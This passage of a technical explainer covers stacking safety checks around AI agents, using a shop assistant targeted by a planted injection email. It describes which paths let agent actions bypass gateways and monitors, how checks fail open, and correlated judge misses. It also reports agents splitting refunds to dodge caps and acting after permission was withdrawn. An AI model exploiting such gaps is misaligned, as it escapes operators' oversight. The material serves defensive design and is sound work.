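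Theodoro tested a version of this method on a live system, repeatedly killing and restarting the programs that carried the logs. The 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. If those count as failures, the success rate falls to just under the 90% target.

The method needs suitable records, which in these tests included the final state of the system, showing what the actions had changed. Without it, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval was barely wider than before but contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. An attacker who hides actions would probably cause this kind of uneven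 loss.

The shop doesn't need an estimate when one trusted system numbers every action. For example, if the payment company numbers the shop's refunds consecutively, the last number is the total, and any number missing from the handler's log identifies a refund that wasn't logged.

### Which actions a control can check

An outside log helps only if the action passes through the system that keeps the log. Kodathala tested two agent programs that had access to a permission gateway but also kept their own built-in tools for commands, files and the web. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway, so the gateway could not block or record it.

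Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure this problem. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calling a local or remote tool, starting another program, opening a network connection directly, and scheduling a job to run later. They consider eight arrangements, one with no control and seven with controls in different places.

The counts below come from an analysis of which paths each arrangement should cover. "Depends" means that coverage varies with how the operator connects the parts. "Prevented" means that something other than the policy check, such as a firewall, blocks the path.

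| Where the control is | Checked | Depends | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| The same again, with local tools also sent through the gateway | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| The agent program's own permission checks | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Permission checks plus a gateway for remote tools | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
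| Policy engine inside the agent program | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Operating system kernel | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A gateway is a program that passes messages between the agent and its tools. It receives each message in full, so it can identify a request to send an email and read the recipient and the text. But if the agent runs a script that connects to a mail server directly, no message reaches the gateway.

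The kernel is the core of the operating system. Any program that opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network has to go through it, so a monitor there can observe nearly everything an agent does on the machine. But its records include little context. For the planted email, it might record that a process connected to a certain address, but not that the process was sending customer records or that the user had asked only for a summary and a refund. The monitor also records every other program's activity, which someone has to separate from the agent's.

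Five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement except the kernel. They include scheduled jobs and programs that keep running in the background after the tool call finishes.

Guardscope also tests real controls. It replays a fixed set of 15 actions without a language model, so every run is the same. Before the test starts, the control must refuse and log a forbidden action, which confirms that it is working. A separate sensor in the kernel then records what happens, and guardscope compares the sensor's record with the control's log. An action counts as checked if the control recorded a decision about it, and as bypassed if it took effect without one. A refusal counts only if the sensor confirms that the action didn't happen.

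Permission checks and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls in the test. The other eight actions, such as writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without any check. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. The eighth was a type of network message that it does not monitor. Running both sets of controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

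ActPlane's result also falls well short of what the table suggests for a kernel control. The table shows what a kernel control could check, but a real product checks only the operations its developers chose to monitor.

The 15 test actions used only four of the table's 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. Some of those results are debatable. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's built-in file edits as an example of a path that bypasses an agent program's own permission checks, but Claude Code does apply permission rules to edits. They also conclude that adding a gateway to permission checks covers no extra paths, although in their own analysis a gateway covers some of the uncertain paths if the operator connects it correctly.

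The list of paths may not be complete either. It doesn't include tools that run on the model provider's servers, which no monitor on the operator's machine can observe. A "checked" action is one that the control made a decision about, but Guardscope doesn't measure whether the decision was right.

The shop's assistant has far fewer paths than a coding agent because it has only four tools and can't run commands. As long as the code behind those tools does nothing unexpected, the handler's log should cover nearly everything the assistant does. Adding a tool that runs scripts would open several of the other paths. The log would then include the call that started a script, but not what the script did.

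## Joining the checks: order, verdicts and failures

The code that joins the checks matters as much as the checks themselves. Even if every check in the shop's handler works correctly, the planted email could still go out. The handler might send it before the rule layer's verdict arrives, or continue without a verdict after the rule layer crashes.

The shop might join them as follows. Every step also writes to the audit record.

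```
request = normalise(what the user typed)
if content_check(request) = block: refuse and stop

repeat for at most 30 steps:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool calls: leave the loop

    for each call in reply:
        call = final_form(call)       # restore placeholders, tidy arguments
        verdict = rules(call)
        if verdict = unsure: verdict = judge(request, call)
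        if verdict = review: verdict = ask_supervisor(call)

        if verdict = allow:
            result = normalise(run(call))     # exactly the call just checked
            if injection_scan(result) = alarm: withdraw risky tools
            add redact(result) to context
        else:
            add the reason for the refusal to context

if the steps ran out: tell the user and stop
answer = sanitise(reply)
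if content_check(answer) = block: answer = a short refusal
send answer
```

The rules return "unsure" only for calls that the shop has chosen to send to the judge, such as refunds. They still block any call that no rule covers.

### What runs first and what can wait

The rules run before the judge because they take milliseconds and the judge takes a second or more. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking an agent's plans and answers, likewise calls a judge only where fixed checks can't decide. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts fixed rules first, then classifiers, then a language model. This order saves money, but it has the same weakness as auto mode's fast filter, so a cheap check should allow a call outright only when the check's mistakes would be rare or harmless.

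Checks that don't depend on each other can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one. Claude Code does this with hooks, which are checks that users add at fixed points in the agent's work. According to Anthropic, all the hooks that match an event run at the same time, so one hook can't use text that another has cleaned.

A check can also run alongside the model. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes "preflight" checks, which finish before the model starts, and input checks, which run at the same time as the model. If an input check flags a problem, the application discards the model's reply. OpenAI recommends waiting for the check to finish first if starting the agent would be too costly or risky. Even when they run in parallel, the handler should hold any tool call until the check has finished.

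The handler must also decide whether to stop at the first block. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) run their fixed checks in order and return the first refusal. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) builds and tests Oathpost, a permission system that evaluates every rule and lists all the results. Suppose the assistant proposes a £120 refund for a ticket that arrived too late. If it learns only that the amount is too high, it will probably propose £45 and be refused again because the ticket was late. Checking every rule takes little compute, but there is no reason to run a judge once a rule has blocked the call.

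Some checks can run after the action. Oathpost has an "observe" mode that records what the policy would have decided but lets the action proceed, which is useful for trying out new rules. Late checks also suit actions that the handler can undo, and Fokou's system saves the current state before a destructive action so that it can be reversed. The handler should wait for every verdict before an action it can't undo, such as issuing a refund or sending an email.

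The amount of checking can also depend on the action's risk. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) proposes a simple limit check for medium-risk actions, one independent validator for high-risk actions and a vote among several validators for critical ones. The shop could check a ticket lookup with rules alone and a refund with both the rules and the judge.

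### When checks disagree

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to take the strictest one, so a single block stops the command. Adding a check can then only make the handler stricter, but no check can overrule another's false alarm, as in the earlier version of Yang's system.

A later check can instead overturn an earlier flag, as the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode does. This works when the first check flags calls on weak evidence. It would be a mistake to let a later check overturn a firm limit, such as a £100 cap on refunds, because planted text or a clever argument might persuade the judge to approve a larger refund.

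The handler can also weigh several scores together. In the audit entry for ticket 4417, the injection scanner's score of 0.31 was too low to raise an alarm, and an email to an address the shop has never used is only mildly suspicious. Together, the two signs could raise a combined score enough to justify a block. But someone has to choose the weights or train a model to find them, and staff may struggle to understand the result.

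A vote requires agreement from a set number of validators, such as two out of three. Oathpost is stricter. It requires two separate programs to agree on which rules a call breaks, and it returns no decision if they disagree. Shaw deliberately introduced faults into these programs and their shared code. Of the faults that loaded, 66% made the programs disagree on at least one test case. A fault in the shared code can change both answers in the same way, so agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right.

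### Agent-Sentry's three layers

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) combines weighted scores with a judge that settles the unclear cases. It checks calls that change something, such as payments and emails, and learns from records of earlier runs, including where each argument came from.

| Layer | What it examines | Possible verdicts | Decisions settled |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Classifier | The order of calls and the source of each argument | Allow, block, pass on | 96.1% |
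| Allowlist | Whether sensitive values are familiar and come from a trusted source | Allow, pass on | 0.8% |
| Judge | The user's request, the call and extracts from outside text | Allow, block | 3.1% |

The classifier turns 17 features into a probability that the call is malicious. It allows the call below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and sends anything in between to the next layer. The two later layers can't correct the classifier's mistakes on calls it has already allowed or blocked.

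On a benchmark the team generated, the full system wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless tasks and missed 3.2% of attacks. The judge took 1.2 seconds per call but ran so rarely that the system added an average of only 0.073 seconds per task.

Most of the benefit was speed. With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone wrongly blocked 2.0% of harmless tasks and missed 4.6% of attacks, but it added 2.4 seconds per task. With a basic prompt, it blocked 18.0% of harmless tasks and missed 24.5% of attacks.

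The system did worse on unfamiliar work. When the team trained it on the generated benchmark and tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it blocked 35.6% of harmless tasks and missed 9.1% of attacks. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this partly to requests that leave important details, such as an account number, for the agent to find in a file. The shop's staff make such requests every day when they type a ticket number and leave the rest to the assistant. The shop would need to train the classifier on its own records, and probably retrain it whenever the work changed.

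### A latency budget for ten calls

The checks add roughly this much time to a task with N tool calls:

added time = request check + N × (rules + s × judge + scan) + answer check

Here s is the share of calls that go to the judge. For a ten-call task, assume the following timings:

- 0.2 seconds for the request check, and the same for checking and sanitising the answer.
- 0.04 seconds for the rules, close to the median that Shaw measured for a check inside the agent's own program, including the audit entry.
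- 0.05 seconds to scan each tool result.
- 1.2 seconds for the judge, as in Agent-Sentry.

Everything except the judge then adds 1.3 seconds. Assume also that the task would take 36 seconds without any checks, made up of 11 model calls of 3 seconds each and 10 tool runs of 0.3 seconds each.

| Calls sent to the judge | Judge | Other checks | Total added | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All ten | 12.0 s | 1.3 s | 13.3 s | 37% |
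| Two | 2.4 s | 1.3 s | 3.7 s | 10% |
| 3.1% on average | 0.4 s | 1.3 s | 1.7 s | 5% |

Running the request check alongside the model would save at most 0.2 seconds. Sending two calls to the judge instead of all ten would save 9.6 seconds, so the shop should work on that first. Moving the rules to a separate gateway would add about half a second over the ten calls, based on Shaw's median of 91.8 milliseconds. A supervisor who takes two minutes to approve a refund would add far more time than all the automatic checks together.

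### Clean the text before checking it

A check should examine the text that the handler will use. If the model writes a customer's email address with a stray space at the end, a rule that compares the raw text will block a harmless email. It is more dangerous if the handler decodes a disguised command after the rules have run, because no check remains to catch the harmful part.

Decoding can go wrong, so Yang's earlier system checks the original command and every decoded version, then keeps the most severe result. An extra decoding step can therefore reveal new dangers without hiding any already found.

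ZeptoClaw, an open-source personal assistant, shows how the order works in real code. In version 0.8.2, one function scans text in five steps:

1. It cuts anything longer than 100,000 bytes.
2. It looks for invalid characters and for excessive spacing or repetition.
3. It looks for secrets, blocking private keys and redacting some other kinds of key.
4. It applies policy rules, such as those against reading system files or injecting database commands.
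5. It looks for injected instructions, and changes suspicious text without blocking it.

The scan stops at the first block. If nothing is blocked, the function collects any warnings and returns the text with any changes. Redaction comes third, so the policy and injection checks receive the redacted text.

The last step's position is riskier because it can change text that has already passed the policy rules, and no rule is applied to the new version. The handler could fix this by running the policy rules again after any change. In the fourth step, when a policy rule requires sanitisation, the function marks the text as modified and adds a warning, but the step doesn't change the text.

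ZeptoClaw runs the same five steps on a tool's arguments and on its results. This is simple, but arguments and results carry different risks. As with ClawGuard, redacting a key from the arguments can break a call that needs it. Code that is harmless to save in a file can also look like a command-line attack. For such cases, a developer can switch off a named policy rule for one scan and leave the others active.

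### Bind an approval to what will run

An approval should cover only the exact call that the handler runs, as in the support agent that Stevens describes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in which Cursor, OpenClaw or Claude Code went beyond what a user or a policy had approved. In 12, the approval had never covered the action that ran, for example because the screen left out some of a command's arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

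Agent frameworks differ in how tightly they connect an approval decision to the call it applies to. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature matched decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list, while OpenHands ran every waiting action once the user confirmed. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties a decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which is much safer.

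Even an exact match doesn't cover facts outside the call. Suppose a colleague refunds the lamp by phone while the assistant waits for a supervisor to approve the same refund. The arguments haven't changed and the approval is genuine, but the customer would now get the money twice. The system that makes the change should therefore recheck the approval and the facts behind it in the same indivisible step as the change. It should also use up the approval so that nobody can run the call again. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, these extra checks added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

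Ordinary agent tests can miss this problem. In a simulated shop, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent changed an order. Without the extra check, four of the five models made the change in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark gave every run full marks. The check blocked every such change.

### When a check gives no verdict

A handler fails closed if it blocks an item when a check crashes, times out or gives no verdict. It fails open if it lets the item pass. Several widely used tools fail open unless the developer changes a setting, and the settings can have misleading names. OpenAI's Guardrails library calls its default "Fail-Safe Mode", but in this mode a check that can't run reports that it found no problem. For example, if a developer mistypes the name of the guard model, every request passes that check. The alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error when a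 check can't run.

Claude Code's hooks have a similar weakness. Anthropic explains that if a hook depends on a tool server that isn't connected, the hook reports an error and execution continues. The call still goes through Claude Code's normal permission checks, because a failed hook doesn't count as approval. But a team that relied on the hook to enforce a rule of its own loses that protection. A newer setting lets some kinds of hook block the action when they fail.

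A missing verdict can be treated as a pass. On GitHub, for example, a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) therefore recommends that a check on an agent's work fail explicitly when the evidence is missing.

Reddy and colleagues deliberately let a call run when one of their checks crashes (failing open), so that bugs in the checks don't block good calls. This is reasonable in their simulated airline, where a wrong cancellation harms nobody. Yang's earlier system instead sends the action to a person when the judge is unavailable or the program hits an internal error.

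An attacker may be able to cause the failure. Shaw ran 1,360 generated test cases through Oathpost and found five containing a whole number too large for one component to process. That component treated the number as an over-long input and did not request a decision. In sessions that failed closed, it blocked the call but left no record of a decision. In sessions that failed open, which is Oathpost's default, it didn't stop the call and only counted a gap in the evidence.

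Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on what the action could do. The shop should fail closed for refunds and emails, even though an outage would then stop both. It could let a summary request through if the content guard is down, because the checks on tool calls would still be running. Sending an over-long ticket to a person would be better than rejecting it or letting it through unchecked. If the handler truncates the ticket instead, it must give the model only the part it checked.

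The whole task needs a time limit, as does each check. With a ten-second timeout on the judge, ten checks that time out could add 100 seconds to the budget above. The handler should also ignore any verdict that arrives after it has given up on a call. Otherwise, a late approval might release a refund that staff have since issued by hand.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

A useful refusal gives the reason and a permitted next step. The check in *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists what is wrong with a call, then instructs the agent to correct it, ask the user for missing information or explain why it can't fulfil the request. The agent may resubmit the call if it judges the call correct. After a second flag, the check instructs the agent to reply to the user instead.

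Reddy and colleagues found that explaining refusals can help an agent finish its work. In their airline test, adding four fixed checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from one check on cancellations. Wrong refusals aren't useful even when clearly explained, and another check was right only 5% of the times it fired.

A permitted alternative also helps. In coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission to publish to the live version of a project. After the refusal, three leading models published in 11 of 12 runs to an approved test version that their instructions had already named as an alternative.

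The refusal shouldn't repeat the planted text, because that would put the attacker's instructions back into the model's context. It also shouldn't reveal a detector's score or threshold, which could help an attacker adjust the next attempt. For the planted email, the handler could return a message that the recipient isn't the customer on this ticket and that the agent should continue with the user's request.

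A truthful reason for blocking a command can still lead to a bad retry. If the assistant learns only that refunds can't exceed £100, it might split the £120 refund into two payments of £60, and both would pass the shop's rule. The message should include an instruction to refund only the damaged item.

Some agents will keep trying after a refusal, so the handler needs a limit on retries, as auto mode has. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), when an agent uses up its attempts, the check blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history and every earlier refusal. This should make it easier for the person to tell a confused agent from one that is following an attacker's instructions.

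## What stacking does to misses and false positives

In the shop's handler, any single check can block a command. Each added check can therefore lower the miss rate by catching harmful commands that the others let through, but it can also raise the false positive rate by blocking harmless ones.

The combined rates are easy to calculate if the checks make their mistakes independently. For n checks with miss rates m₁ to mₙ and false positive rates f₁ to fₙ:

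combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Suppose each check misses 20% of harmful commands and blocks 1% of harmless ones:

| Independent checks | Harmful commands missed | Harmless commands blocked | Harmless 20-command tasks with at least one block |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 45% |
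| 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% | 63% |

Five such checks would miss only about one harmful command in 3,000. But they would block 4.9% of harmless commands, and 63% of harmless 20-command tasks would have at least one command blocked. The agent could finish some of those tasks by trying another way, but the staff would notice the delays.

The last column assumes false positives fall at random. In practice they tend to cluster in unusual tasks, so fewer tasks are blocked, but some are blocked more than once. If false positives were independent, PIGuard would have blocked about 70% of harmless tasks at the rate Liu measured on AgentDojo. The actual figure was 59.8%, and clustering probably explains part of the difference.

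If the handler blocks a command only when a second check confirms the first one's flag, the effect reverses, with fewer false positives and more misses. Two of the checks above would then block only 0.01% of harmless commands but miss 36% of harmful ones. Anthropic accepts a milder version of this tradeoff in auto mode.

Letting an early check exempt items from later ones is also risky. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an early design in which a classifier sent any request it labelled safe straight to the model, with no further defence. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. In the final design, every request goes through the defences.

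### Why most alarms can be false

With one harmful command in 1,000, as in the earlier example of Claude Code's judge, a check that detects 95% of harmful commands and blocks 1% of harmless ones would raise more than ten false alarms for each real one. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If r is the share of commands that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate:

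share of alarms that are real = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even a check that caught every harmful command would leave that share at about 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Stacking checks lowers the share further. The five checks in the table would raise about 49 false alarms per 1,000 commands, and only 2% of their alarms would be real.

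The shop can tolerate many false alarms if the handler only withdraws two tools after each one. If the handler sends every alarm to a supervisor, the supervisor will read about 49 harmless cases for each harmful one.

Published tests usually contain a far higher share of attacks than an operator would meet. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors that read an agent's session record. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share.

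Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors of their own. One caught 77.1% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, this detector would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one. At that rate, 11.7% of alarms would be real if the harmless sessions were all ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all designed to look suspicious.

A monitor that checks every step of a session has many chances to raise a false alarm. AlignmentCheck, a judge that Meta released, flags a whole session if it flags any step. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3 70B, it caught 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions but flagged 17.3% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, fewer than 10% of its alarms would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, false alarms fell to 3.8% of harmless sessions, and the share of alarms that would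 be real rose to 32%. On a second, synthetic benchmark, though, the Sonnet version did slightly worse than the Llama version, and only 5.4% of its alarms would be real.

A check can have a high detection rate and still be useless. *StepShield* (2026) compares a pattern-based guard that caught 86% of rogue agent runs with a language-model judge that caught 95.4%. The guard wrongly flagged 78% of harmless runs, while the judge wrongly flagged 5.6%. At that test's rate of 8.1% rogue runs, about 60% of the judge's alarms are real, compared with 9% of the guard's. If only one run in 1,000 went rogue, fewer than 2% of the judge's alarms would be real.

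### Do the checks miss the same things?

Multiplying miss rates works only if the checks miss different things. If two checks miss exactly the same commands, the second adds nothing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the exact formula for two checks that receive the same item:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent, which leaves only the product m₁m₂, and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same items.

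*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this correlation for checks on agents' actions. The study uses 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked. They include the 189 unfamiliar actions from Yang's earlier work on AgentTrust. The stack has one rule layer, with 174 text patterns, and four judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Each check received the proposed action but not the user's request.

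The results for two pairs show the difference between adding a rule layer and adding another judge:

| Pair | Miss rate of each | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rule layer and the judge missed about as many actions together as independent checks would. The two judges together missed almost five times as many as independence predicts (φ ≈ 0.43). About half of the dangerous actions that got past one judge also got past the other.

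To make such results easier to compare, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For two checks, g is √(m₁m₂), the geometric mean of their miss rates. The formula gives the number of independent checks, each with miss rate g, that would produce the measured joint miss rate. For the two judges:

ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

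The second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have. The rule layer and the judge together were equivalent to about 2.1 full layers.

The measure can overstate what a second check adds when the two miss rates are far apart. Suppose one check misses 1% of harmful actions, and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The second check adds nothing, but the formula still gives 1.7. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside each result. For the two pairs in the table, that value is between 1.0 and 1.1, so the comparison between them is fair.

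The same pattern held for the other pairs. With the stricter way of counting misses described below, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge was equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 layers. Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since GPT-5.5 paired with a DeepSeek model was equivalent to about 1.3 layers.

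Judges make correlated mistakes on other work too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. This figure comes from a different formula than Yang's, so the two aren't directly comparable. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

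It isn't clear why judges fail together. They may share a weakness, or some actions may be hard for any judge. Yang tried to separate these explanations by measuring how often the other checks got each action wrong. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it. Disguised commands got past two judges at once less often than plain ones did, so they don't appear to be a shared weakness.

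The result for the rule layer is encouraging but does not prove that it fails independently of the judges. Yang found no correlation between its misses and any judge's, but a formal test could not rule out a moderate correlation. On 558 risky shell scripts from another team, every check missed most of the scripts, and the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still calls it a key unanswered question whether an agent's layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

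The error rates of single checks were much less stable than the overlap between pairs of checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one set of verdicts and 76 in another, although the recorded version was the same and only the method of collecting verdicts had changed. In both sets, the judges overlapped heavily with one another and hardly at all with the rule layer.

### What a new check adds

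Teams that want to add a check usually look at its accuracy when tested alone. That figure can be misleading because it includes harmful actions that the existing checks already catch. Yang measured the added value directly by counting, for each possible group of three judges, how many dangerous actions the group missed and the new check caught.

| Check added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra actions caught, out of 560 |
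|---|---:|---:|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 |
| A list of 50 blocked patterns | 85.7% | 2 to 3 |

The rule layer and the average judge were about equally accurate alone, but the rule layer added far more to the stack. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because the judges already caught nearly all the additional actions those rules caught. The crude list of 50 patterns missed most dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had let through.

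This finding about the cloud rules rests on fewer than 20 newly caught actions, nearly all from one collection, and it doesn't mean extra rules are always wasted. A team that wants to improve its stack should first write new rules or prompts for the harmful actions that got past every existing check.

The numbers also depend on how the test counts a verdict of "review", which GPT-5.5 gave for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The table above counts a review as a miss, so GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of these actions and did not stand out from the other judges. Counting reviews as catches lowers its miss rate to 1.4% and makes it the most accurate judge.

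Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice. In one, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 dangerous actions that the other three judges had missed, but eight of those verdicts were reviews. Whether those eight count as catches depends on whether someone reads the reviews properly, and Yang had no data on that. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, so the shop shouldn't assume that every review ends in a block. It could plant a few obviously wrong refunds in the supervisor's queue and measure how many are blocked.

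Independent errors are also not enough if a check misses many dangerous actions. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the unfamiliar actions it should have blocked, compared with only about 6% in the other two collections. If its errors are independent of a judge's, the rule layer lets through about six of every 100 dangerous actions that the judge misses in a familiar setting, but 53 of every 100 in an unfamiliar one.

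The same thing could happen at the shop if its rules, like Yang's, only looked for known dangers. Denying by default avoids this.

### Different evidence instead of more votes

Yang's checks all received the same text. Checks that use different evidence may make fewer of the same mistakes, because an attacker who falsifies one record fools only the checks that rely on it. For example, three judges that all read ticket 4417 could accept the same false claim about the refund policy, but a rule that looks up the order in the shop's database would be unaffected.

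*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this idea on payments. Twelve small models each compared a proposed payment with one of three sources of evidence. Every attack that reliably got a model to approve a fraud came through a single source and fooled only the models that read it. The best rule that counted approvals blocked 7.4% of correct payments. A rule requiring approvals based on at least two different sources was equally safe and blocked 0.9%.

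The source-counting rule has limits. One attack made so many models block a correct payment that the remaining approvals all came from one source, so no rule for combining the 12 models could have handled every attack. Adding a fixed rule engine, which compares fields and can't be persuaded, solved this for the attacks in the test. The experiment also covers only payments that can be checked against independent records, which don't exist for a request such as tidying up old files.

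### Comparing stacks at the same false positive rate

A fair comparison between a stack and a single check holds the total false positive rate fixed, because a stack can seem better simply by blocking more of everything. If two checks share a 1% false positive allowance, each has to use a higher threshold than it would alone, so each catches less.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* makes this comparison for seven monitors, some that read the request and some that read the model's internal calculations. The test uses 344 harmful requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them at a 1% false positive rate.

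| Arrangement | False positive rate | Requests missed, out of 344 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single monitor | 1.0% | 153 |
| Best pair, each with its own 1% allowance | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best single monitor with a lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| All seven monitors sharing one allowance | 1.0% | 184 |

The best pair seems to catch 45 more requests than the best single monitor. But lowering the single monitor's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the pair would have gained 37 of those 45. When pairs had to share the 1% allowance and a flag from either monitor counted, no pair did better than the best monitor alone. Stacking all seven did worse, because the weaker monitors used up part of the allowance without catching much.

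In 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, both missed the same request more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Ordinary changes in wording caused this, without any attacker. Averaging two monitors' scores worked slightly better than blocking a request when either flagged it, but averaging beat the best single monitor for only one pair.

These monitors all detect the same thing, but the shop's checks do different jobs. The shop therefore has good reason to keep both its refund rule and its content guard, even if neither improves the other's results. The comparison is a reason not to buy a second content guard to make up for the first one's errors.

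### The assembled stack behaves differently

Even accurate measurements of each check can mispredict how the whole stack performs, because one check can change another's input. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tests seven safeguards around a language model, first separately and then together. They are two text filters, a guard model, two detectors that read the model's internal state, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that sends the model several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of its answers.

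The researchers counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused. For the prediction, they combined the results of the separate tests and counted every prompt that at least one safeguard had refused.

| Harmless prompts | Model alone | Predicted from separate tests | All seven together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 written to match the harmful set | 8% | 60% | 83% |
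| 400 from OR-Bench | 16% | 90% | 99.5% |

Of the 100 matched prompts, the model answered 23 with each safeguard alone but not with all seven together. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. If the safeguards' errors had been independent, they would have refused 81% of the first set. Because they tended to refuse the same prompts, the total should have been only 60%, but their effects on each other raised it above 81%.

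The separate tests also underestimated how often attacks succeed. With the guard model removed, the predicted success rate on harmful requests was 47%, but the actual rate was 57% when the researchers attacked the six remaining safeguards together. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

Luck in the attacks may explain part of that gap. The attack program searches at random, so it sometimes fails on a request it could have broken. When a safeguard is tested separately, that failure counts as a block. When the researchers ran the same attack repeatedly on the unprotected model, it succeeded about 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. The joint formula predicts that two such runs would both succeed on only 67% of requests, even though the model had no safeguards. The predictions for the four pairs were between 59% and 67%.

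This correlation between two runs of the same attack with no safeguards is also the right baseline for judging whether two safeguards share a weakness. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.03 above the baseline, which itself varied by 0.09, so the study did not show that any pair was more correlated than two runs of one attack. The safeguards were still not independent, and much of the overlap came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others.

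The target models are a serious limitation. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B are both small and date from 2023. Most attacks succeed against Vicuna, while Llama 2 resists so many that the researchers could not make some of the comparisons. Llama 2 also refused half of the matched harmless prompts without any safeguards. A current model would probably give very different percentages. How the safeguards affected each other is more likely to carry over to current models, because any check that rewrites a prompt changes what later checks receive.

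Newer systems have similar problems. *NRT-Bench* (2026) reports on attacks against agents operating simulated control rooms. Adding the full set of guardrails cut the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points for agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, but raised it by 9.8 points for those running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper suggests that the guardrails worked only on structured messages, such as action requests, and that the Claude agents more often wrote in ordinary prose. A team that switches to a new model should therefore retest its checks, even if it hasn't changed them.

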